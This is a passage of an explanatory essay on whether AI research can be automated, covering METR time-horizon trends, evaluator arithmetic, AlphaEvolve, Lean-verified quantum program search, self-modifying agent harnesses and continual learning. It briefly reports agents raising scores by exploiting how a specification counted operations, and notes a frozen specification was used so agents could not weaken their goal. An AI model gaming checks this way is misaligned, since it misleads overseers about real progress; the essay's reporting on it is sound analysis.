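A new suite with far longer tasks followed in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The last row of the table comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's account of the update and also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's original series, which began with models from 2019, doubled about every seven months.

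The faster pace continued after models passed the task lengths where progress was unusually easy. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks barely got harder for the models between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed the easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025, so the faster pace could have been an illusion. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to GPT-6 Astra's roughly 40 hours, the horizon doubled about 5.3 times in a little over 18 months, or once every three and a half months. This comparison is rough because it mixes two suites, but all of it lies above the easy stretch.

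### From a work week to a work month

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach a target length is the doubling time multiplied by log<sub>2</sub>(target/current). A work month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour work year.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 3.4 | 13.5 months (spring 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
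| 40 hours, September 2026 | 2.1 | 8 months (spring 2027) | 14 months (November 2027) |

OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher is in the same month as the latest of these dates. Reaching a horizon of a full work year would take another 3.6 doublings. Extrapolating from GPT-6 Astra's horizon, that would happen in the summer of 2028 at the faster rate and at the end of 2029 at the slower one.

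It is unclear whether the rate will hold. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

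The forecast depends on what caused the acceleration. METR attributes roughly 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI and rules out faster growth in computing power as a cause. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. On METR's account, better models help produce the next improvement. If spending is the main cause, the doubling time depends on budgets that can't keep growing at the same rate for long.

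### What the reliability figures imply

A system that works alone for a month needs to succeed more than half the time. How much longer it takes to reach that reliability depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

In the simplest model, an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 0.5<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>, where *h* is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32 times *h*. On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes under this model. It was actually 27 minutes, only 0.09 times the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 on the same suite, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures of 137 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, a ratio of 0.18.

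Putting the two horizons of Opus 4.5 into METR's formula gives *b* = 0.58, a much flatter curve than a constant failure rate would produce:

| Task length | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 79% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 40% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 21% |

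Part of this flatness may come from the fitting. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a technique that tends to flatten such curves. But METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the flatness is also partly real, because the model consistently failed some tasks of a given length rather than failing at random. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

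Running more copies therefore helps only up to a limit. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern of results, and assuming a 50% chance per attempt on the tasks with mixed results, three attempts would solve about 62% of the tasks, and no number of attempts would solve more than two thirds.

People who hold the view can answer that the gap only delays the result. METR finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons, so models would reach a work month at 80% some time after reaching it at 50%. With a ratio of 0.32, the delay is 1.6 doublings, or about six and a half months at four months each. With a ratio of 0.09, it is 3.4 doublings, or nearly 14 months, which moves the date from spring 2027 to the summer of 2028. Starting from the 80% horizon gives an earlier date. Naam estimates that Claude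 Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026. Reaching a work month from there takes 5.4 doublings, which gives a date around the end of 2027.

When the required success rate is higher, the shape of the curve matters far more than the rate of doubling. If a model with a 50% horizon of 167 hours had a constant failure rate, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of nearly two and a half hours. If its curve were as flat as Opus 4.5's, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. Nobody knows which is closer, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

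Research doesn't always need a 99% success rate, however. A laboratory can run ten attempts, keep the two that worked and still gain a lot, provided it can tell which ones worked.

### Work that no program can score

A program can check whether an agent has completed a task in METR's main suite. The tasks are self-contained, well specified and require no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the code. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. So a horizon of 167 hours would not mean that a model could do a researcher's job for a month.

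Naam argues that records of real work already show the difference. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own agents, he estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark trend would suggest tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap comes from how task length is measured, since an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three at OpenAI. If the gap stays constant, even the full factor of 33 is a lag of only five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A widening gap would be a serious problem for the extrapolation,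 but a few months of data from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

METR's November update also included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. These results provide little evidence of how fast models are improving at such work, and Anthropic expects them to improve. In its own test, Anthropic had models propose the next step at points where a researcher had taken a detour. The share of suggestions that were better than the researcher's choice rose from 51% to 64% in five months. Where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

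Reinforcement learning could speed up that improvement only if something can score the judgement. Another model could do the scoring, but in METR's update, models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Experts could do it instead, but eight attempts at each of 1,000 research proposals would need 8,000 reviews, which at an hour each would take one expert about four years of full-time work.

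## The view that the system around the model makes the difference

A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries is unreliable on its own. But if a program can recognise a correct answer, a system that makes 50 tries and discards the failures will usually find a solution. People who hold this view therefore look for research ability in how a system organises many calls to the model.

Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* that large projects need several kinds of expertise, parallel work, independent checks and a lasting record of progress. A single agent has to fit all of this into one context and one sequence of steps, and they argue that a stronger model or a longer context window wouldn't solve that problem. Their case rests on reasoning about organisation rather than an experiment, and systems that have found things people hadn't provide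 better evidence.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves programs by a process modelled on natural selection. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, which can be naive, and an evaluator that scores any candidate. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the better programs from its store and builds a prompt around them.
2. Gemini models propose changes to the programs. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas and a more powerful one supplies deeper suggestions.
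3. The system compiles and runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the store, and the system discards the rest.

If the store kept only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill with near copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two remedies. The island method evolves several separate populations side by side, while MAP-Elites sorts programs by traits such as length or complexity and keeps the best of each kind. A long, clumsy program can stay in the store this way and later supply an idea that the fastest one lacks.

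The store keeps the programs found so far, and each call to the model needs only the few in its prompt. The search can therefore run for a very long time without a growing history to compact.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results in several fields:

- **Data-centre scheduling.** A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. Google had used it for over a year by then.
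- **Kernels** (short, heavily used routines that run on AI chips). AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- **Circuits.** It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and after checking that the circuit still worked, Google built the change into a coming AI chip.
- **Matrix multiplication.** It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's method from 1969 twice takes 49.

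Anyone can verify the last result by working through the algebra, but only Google can check the first. The kernel is also an example of a large local gain having a small effect on the whole system. If making it 23% faster cut training time by 1%, the kernel had taken up only about 5% of that time.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing AI chips. The system had found better rules for managing a cache in two days, while a similar effort by people had taken months. In a task very close to the `train.py` job, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Google picked these as its most significant results, so they don't show how often the method fails.

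The method doesn't depend entirely on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system built on the same idea and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

The system around the model depends on people, though how much varies. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems and set up most of them within hours. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Most scientific problems lack the nearly complete scoring rule that comes with a well-known mathematical problem.

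### The same method on the training script

For the `train.py` job, a system like AlphaEvolve would put the script in its store, and its evaluator would measure running time and accuracy. Suppose it generates 1,000 candidates. It could run the tests on each and train it for two minutes, which would take about 33 hours of processor time. It could then train the most promising 50 in full three times each, which would add 37.5 hours at 15 minutes a run. On eight graphics processors, the search would take about nine hours.

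The search could keep the 11-minute version, which the engineering agent had abandoned because its larger batches lowered accuracy. A later call might combine it with a higher learning rate, which sometimes restores the lost accuracy.

With so many candidates, some will look good by luck. Repeated runs of this script typically differ from their average by about 0.2 percentage points. If the evaluator accepts any candidate that reaches 91.0% in one run, and 200 candidates have a true accuracy of 90.6%, about 2% of them, or four or five, will pass by chance. If the evaluator averages three runs instead, the chance that even one of them passes falls to about 5%.

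More runs won't help if the search adapts to the specific photographs the evaluator uses. Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, saw a similar problem when agents chose training data, rewards and the order of examples for other models. In one mathematics task, the average score visible to the agents rose from 45.6% for their first strategies to 54.4% at the end. The strategies they finally chose also beat simple baselines on hidden tests, by as much as 5.85 points averaged over four benchmarks. But the later gains in the visible score didn't always carry over to the hidden tests. The plant team would need to keep some photographs out of the search and use them only once, at the end.

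### The arithmetic of checking

If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 5% and 50 tries, this comes to 92%. To benefit from it, the system needs an evaluator that can pick out the right answer. Suppose the evaluator accepts every right answer but also passes a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

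*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* and *f* are both 5%, only 51% of the accepted answers are right. More tries don't raise that percentage. On average, 50 tries produce 2.5 right answers and 2.4 wrong ones that pass, and 500 tries produce 25 right answers and 24 wrong ones that pass.

| Chance of success per try | Share right if 5% of wrong answers pass | If 1% pass | If 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
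| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

So harder problems need a stricter evaluator as well as more attempts. An evaluator good enough for routine repairs may be nearly useless for a discovery the model makes once in 1,000 attempts.

Errors also accumulate when later work builds on earlier results. If 51% of accepted results are right and a conclusion depends on three of them, the chance that all three are right is about 13%.

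The formula for repeated tries leaves out the fact that AlphaEvolve's tries build on one another, which helps it a great deal. One of its results in matrix multiplication took 15 successive changes to a program. Suppose each change had a 5% chance of turning up in a given try. The chance of a single try producing all 15 would be about 3 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If the evaluator rewards each change as it appears, the system needs about 20 tries for each one, or 300 in total. A test that only passes or fails the finished program would give the system no basis for choosing which intermediate changes to keep.

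This explains why the method suits kernels, circuits and schedules, where scoring a design takes little compute and the score is accurate and sensitive to small improvements. It suits the metal bracket less well, because simulating the bracket is slow and imperfect. For a choice between research programmes, a meaningful score may take months, so the system can make very few tries.

### Proof as an evaluator

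Mathematics offers the strictest evaluator available. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. Perlavisión's *De Google DeepMind, llega una IA para las matemáticas* reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines language models, evolutionary search and Lean, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. If the checker had accepted wrong proofs for 5% of the other 344 Erdős problems, the 9 genuine solutions would have been mixed with about 17 false ones. Critics point out that some of the solutions already existed in the literature, and that people had to supervise the translation of problems into Lean.

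In November 2026, Google applied a similar approach to quantum computing. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) wanted programs that use fewer resources. The programs were for machines that don't exist yet, so nobody could test them by running them. Researchers wrote a specification in Lean that states what a program must do and how to count the resources it uses. Independent teams of agents, all using Gemini 4, looked for a program and wrote proofs that it was correct and used no more resources than they claimed. A separate verifier checked each proof against a frozen copy of the specification, because agents could otherwise have weakened the statement they had to prove.

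Teams record verified programs, useful partial proofs and dead ends in a shared wiki. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), agents from each team also meet every four hours in a virtual conference to compare ideas.

The researchers measured resource use as the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer's memory, multiplied by the number of times a particularly resource-intensive operation is performed. Resource use fell by a factor of 11.8 for a simulation used in fusion research, 8.2 for a simulation of a light-sensitive molecule, and 2.5 for a simulation of an enzyme that breaks down medicines. For a common arithmetic routine, it fell by a factor of 290. This was the only case where ordinary computers could test many of the candidates within seconds. Most of the routine's gain came from this fast testing, and formal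 proof then allowed a wider search that cut resource use by another 11%.

How the teams were organised seems to have mattered. In the molecule simulation, the largest single improvement, a 34% cut, began as one team's conference proposal, which another team refined and proved. Across the three scientific problems, Shirobokov and colleagues traced 61% of the reduction to ideas from within the team that made the improvement, 24% to conferences and 15% to the wiki. These shares don't measure what a single team would have found with the same total computing budget.

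No one had independently evaluated Google's figures when Infobae reported them, but Google published the programs and proofs, so anyone can run the checker. The comparisons also depend on which earlier programs were chosen as baselines, and Lean can't check that choice.

Lean also cannot check whether a specification describes the right problem. Some agents improved their scores without improving the circuit by exploiting how a specification counted one kind of operation, until the researchers and teams revised the specification. Other specifications ruled out good ideas. The one for the enzyme fixed the mathematical representation of the molecule, although recent progress on such problems has come partly from better representations. Agents took over the search for solutions, but people still chose all the problems.

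### When a model does the checking

Google's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, gives mathematicians a workspace in which agents pursue several lines of investigation at once. The system gives the agents tools and requires rounds of review. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) in a test on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very difficult set. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it uses, had scored 19%. Epoch AI entered the problems, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress.

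That is a large gain without any change in the weights, and the blind test makes it more convincing than a developer's own figures. But a system with parallel branches and repeated reviews makes many more calls than a model answering once, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. The sample of 48 problems is also too small to measure the gain precisely. The co-mathematician failed to solve two problems that at least one earlier system had solved.

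The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, 2026), attempts the whole cycle of machine-learning research. It proposes ideas and searches the literature to check whether they are new. It then writes experiments and explores variations of them in a branching tree, spending more effort on the promising branches. Finally, it plots the results, writes a paper and has a model review it.

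In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it, as arranged beforehand. Workshops accept papers more readily than the main conference, and people had selected the three from a larger number. The result shows that the system can produce a paper that reviewers find acceptable. Reviewers rarely rerun a paper's experiments, so acceptance is much weaker evidence that the findings are right than a Lean proof is.

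Another model can be a useful check if it makes different mistakes. Two independent reviewers that each pass 5% of wrong answers would together pass only 0.25%. If 5% of tries succeeded, 95% of the answers they accepted would be right. The second reviewer adds nothing if both miss exactly the same faults. Google tries to make reviewers more independent in Teamwork, a system released in November 2026. According to РБК-Україна's *Google зібрала ШІ-агентів у команди*, Teamwork's critics and auditors check an answer without relying on the first agent's reasoning. But if the agents are copies of one model, separate contexts can't remove the blind spots they all acquired in training.

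Building verification into the system also works better than asking the agent to verify. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran agents more than 18,000 times on four scientific tasks. Giving an agent a dedicated verification tool substantially changed how it verified its answer, while telling it to verify hardly did. About 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same set-up, which is encouraging for a system that can make several tries and recognise the best. The runs lasted at most 20 minutes and used models from one family, so the percentage may differ for longer research.

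### Systems that rewrite their own harness

A harness is a program, so an engineering agent can edit it. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. In practice, nobody can prove that a new tool or prompt will help an agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a coding benchmark.

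The system starts with one simple agent that has a command line and a file editor, and it never changes the model's weights. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the records of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a new agent. The system then tests the new agent and keeps it if it can still edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent.

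After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view files by line and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They had also added a step that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best.

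Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest agent, one bad edit made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have discarded them.

Much of this improvement was catching up with existing agents. The first agent was deliberately basic, and the best one matched a good open-source agent designed by people but fell short of the best commercial ones. But the improvements carried over to other models, which suggests that they didn't depend on one model. The improved agent's score rose from the first agent's 19% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23% to 33% with o3-mini.

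Later systems let agents change more of the process or choose parents differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by its descendants. An agent that scores 40% but has offspring scoring 55% may be a better parent than one that scores 45% but whose offspring have stalled. Live-SWE-Agent edits its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. In Hyperagents, agents can also rewrite the procedure that makes the changes, and the gains extend across several fields. ScienceBuddy alternates between revising the harness and training the model, as Ding and colleagues note, so it combines this view with the one that relies on better models.

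All these systems still need a way to score each new harness. A coding benchmark works well for the Darwin Gödel Machine because editing a harness is a coding task, so an agent that improves at one should improve at the other. To evolve a harness for choosing research problems, the system would need a benchmark of research choices, and each of the 80 rounds would have to wait for the benchmark's results.

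### Research as a set of services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives the fullest argument that automating research doesn't require one long-lived agent. Drexler starts from how people already develop technology, which is through many separate tasks with their own inputs, outputs and deadlines. What he calls a service does one kind of task with limited time and resources, delivers the result and stops. One service might propose circuits, another might simulate them and a third might look for flaws in the simulation.

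Other services can do the work of AI development, such as selecting data, training models and testing them. As these services improve, they help to produce better ones, including better development services. This improvement takes place across a body of technology, and no single system has to rewrite itself or pursue a goal beyond its task. Drexler was mainly interested in the safety of this arrangement, in which people can inspect and limit each service separately.

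The main objection is that a single agent would do the job better than separate services and so outcompete them. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which choose their own actions, data and experiments will outperform those that only answer questions. A long research project also depends on an understanding of the whole that nobody writes down completely. Every handover between services loses some of that understanding, much as compaction does, and the people connecting the services will slow the work down.

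Drexler replies that planning can be a service too. Some services propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose among the results. People can set goals and review progress without approving every step, so their oversight needn't slow development. If a task calls for an agent, the services can build one for it. He thinks a general agent could add little, since the services could develop anything it could.

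Google's quantum work gives Drexler's reply some support. No single agent had to carry out the whole project, and ideas passed successfully from one team to another. But each agent ran on a general model rather than the kind of narrow service he describes, and the wiki gave the system a lasting memory. If such a system also chose its next problem from that wiki, it would be hard to distinguish from one long-lived agent.

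His planning services could also let through many bad plans even if their critics rarely make mistakes. If 5% of the proposed research directions are good, and the critics pass all of those and 5% of the bad ones, about half of the plans that reach the people in charge will be bad, and it may take months of experiments to find out which.

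## The view that a different kind of model is needed

Some critics argue that neither more training nor better organisation will produce an autonomous researcher, because the model itself has to change as it works. Human researchers who spend months finding out that a plan was bad usually plan better the next time. An agent with fixed weights can write the lesson down, but its next plan comes from the same model that produced the bad one, with only the note added.

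### Why notes might not be enough

Suppose the plant team asks an agent for a new, unpublished method of training image models. The agent works for six months, runs 2,000 experiments and writes 500 tokens of notes on each. The notes total a million tokens, which the largest context windows can hold. The critics therefore need to show that the notes leave out something a researcher would have gained from the same work.

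Written notes may fail to convey skill. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) compares using today's models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays until the first mistake and then leaves, and the next one starts with written instructions about what went wrong. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became. Patel saw something similar in Claude Code, which often reversed a hard-won optimisation after compaction because the summary omitted the reason for it.

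What a model learned in training can also conflict with its notes. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the OpenAI co-founder described using agents on nanochat, his small clone of ChatGPT. They kept trying to replace the routine he had written for coordinating eight graphics processors with the standard one, which is far more common on the internet. Those models are now old, but original research often departs from standard methods, and a model with fixed weights has to override its training again on every call.

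An agent could keep everything it has read instead of brief notes, but the model's stored calculations for that text, called the key-value cache, take up a lot of memory. Patel told Karpathy that the cache for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 grows by 320 kilobytes per token, while training leaves only about 0.07 bits in the weights for each token of training text, which is 35 million times less. Karpathy therefore describes the weights as a "hazy recollection" and the context as working memory. For this model, a million tokens of working memory would take about 330 gigabytes, several times what one graphics processor holds. Newer designs need much less per token, but the total still grows as the agent reads.

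In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel also argues that experience is useful partly because it is compressed into weights. Someone who has to compress a table of numbers is more likely to find the pattern in it than someone who remembers every number.

Developers can't easily supply the missing skill in advance, either. Patel calls a task "grindable" if many copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. Adding a feature to a program is grindable, but a six-month research project or a new business isn't. Models need many attempts because they learn so little from each. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens takes in 100,000 times as much language as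 a person.

The main weakness of this argument is that models do learn quickly within a session. Patel found that after he rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's next suggestions improved. If models could keep learning this way for six months instead of an afternoon, their weights wouldn't need to change.

### What the critics want instead

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern image recognition, objects mainly to learning from text. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to work at his company AMI Labs on "world models", which predict how a situation will develop. The results of 2026 haven't changed his mind. In a Paris lecture that September, he said that large language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

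LeCun supports this with a calculation, reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical language model trains on 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes of visual information per second, which comes to over 100 terabytes. But much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. LeCun is also talking about human-like intelligence. A system could write excellent training code without a child's understanding of falling objects, so his argument could hold for intelligence in general but not for automated AI research. It applies more directly to the metal bracket example.

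Richard Sutton and David Silver object to AI models learning so much from people. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they proposed agents that learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of people's opinions of their actions. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed.

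According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed believe the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating. On this view, a bigger model with fixed weights would still go out of date, and so would one trained on a very good simulation of research.

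Karpathy wanted much less drastic changes. He told Patel that in ten years, the best systems would probably still be giant neural networks trained in much the same way. He wanted to add an equivalent of sleep, in which a model would go over the day's work, generate practice material from it and store what it had learned in a small set of weights, perhaps a separate set for each user. He also wanted models to memorise fewer facts, so they would rely less on familiar solutions. He guessed that these changes would take about a decade.

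Karpathy's opinion of agents changed within months. In December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and by March he had almost stopped writing code by hand, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). Buntz's *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (2026) reports that in May he joined Anthropic to lead a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pre-training. By October he was describing agents that did years of expert work in weeks, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He now works for a company that sells such agents, and by his own estimate only about 5,000 people have access to the strongest systems, so few outsiders can check the claim. He seems to have changed his mind because of his experience using agents, rather than because models gained anything like sleep.

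Patel's complaint is that models do not learn on the job as people do. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor could learn his preferences over six months as well as a person would. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that developers were paying for training tasks that taught models to use web browsers and Excel, which would make little sense if the developers were close to a model that could learn such skills on its own.

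### A memory that learns during use

In *Titans* (2024), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google add a memory to a language model that continues to learn while the model reads. The memory is a small neural network, *M*. For each token, the model calculates a key *k*, which acts as a label, and a value *v*, which is the content to store. The memory should return *v* when it receives *k*, so its error on token *t* is

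ℓ<sub>t</sub> = ‖*M*<sub>t−1</sub>(*k*<sub>t</sub>) − *v*<sub>t</sub>‖²

The model then changes the memory's weights:

*S*<sub>t</sub> = η<sub>t</sub>*S*<sub>t−1</sub> − θ<sub>t</sub>∇ℓ<sub>t</sub>

*M*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − α<sub>t</sub>)*M*<sub>t−1</sub> + *S*<sub>t</sub>

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The number θ controls the size of the change. The number η controls how much of each change carries over to the next token, which helps the memory store what follows a surprise as well as the surprise itself. The number α controls how fast old content fades. During ordinary training, the model learns to choose all three numbers for each token.

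The memory changes most when the content is least expected. Suppose the memory is a single number, 0.2, and the key is 1. Let the step size θ be 0.1 and the forgetting rate α be 0.05, with nothing carried over from earlier updates. If the value is 1, the gradient is −1.6 and the memory moves to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.35. If the value is 0.25, which is close to what the memory already returns, the gradient is −0.1 and the memory stays at 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.20.

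Unlike a key-value cache, this memory stays the same size however much the model reads. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and could find facts hidden in texts of more than two million tokens. But the memory resets with each new text, so a harness would have to save it to carry experience from one session to the next.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to Titans called Hope, which has a chain of memories that change at different speeds. Each memory adds up its corrections over a fixed number of tokens, then applies them together. A memory that changes every hundred tokens could follow the current error message, while one that changes every hundred thousand could store what many experiments have in common. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 57.2% on a set of language and common-sense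 tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 52.3% for a standard transformer. These tests use short questions, so they don't show whether the slow memories would help with a project lasting months.

At the turn of 2026, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues published a simpler method in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their model keeps only recent text in its cache and stores the rest by continuing to train some of its layers to predict the text it is reading. At three billion parameters, it predicted text about as well as a model with a full cache and was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at retrieving a specific detail from earlier in the text, so an agent would still need a file to check whether it had already tried a particular setting.

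### The problem of forgetting

When a model learns something new in its weights, it can lose what it knew before, because many pieces of knowledge share the same weights. For example, a network whose output is *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> has learned to answer 2 for the inputs (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. It then trains only on a new example, in which the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, training changes only the first weight, to 3. The network now gets the new example right but answers 4 for the old one, even though weights of 3 and −1 would satisfy both.

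The loss, called catastrophic forgetting, can be severe in language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. After ordinary training on the new facts, its score on those questions fell by 89%. With a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, similar to what Karpathy suggested for each user, the score fell by 71%. When the researchers used a model with a large table of memory slots and changed only the slots most specific to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned just as much.

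*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) comes closer to Karpathy's idea of sleep. The same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher has a worked example in its context. Training adjusts the student's predictions on its own attempts to match the teacher's. This moves what the model could do with the example into its weights. Because the student trains on text it generates itself, its other abilities change less. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones, though this is far less than an agent would need to learn over six months of research.

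Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable" using the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. But the best-known evidence for that algorithm concerns a different problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish pairs of image classes, one pair after another. Accuracy on each new pair fell from 89% early on to 77% by the two-thousandth. Continual backprop prevents this decline by regularly resetting a few units that contribute little. A system that learns for years would need to avoid both problems.

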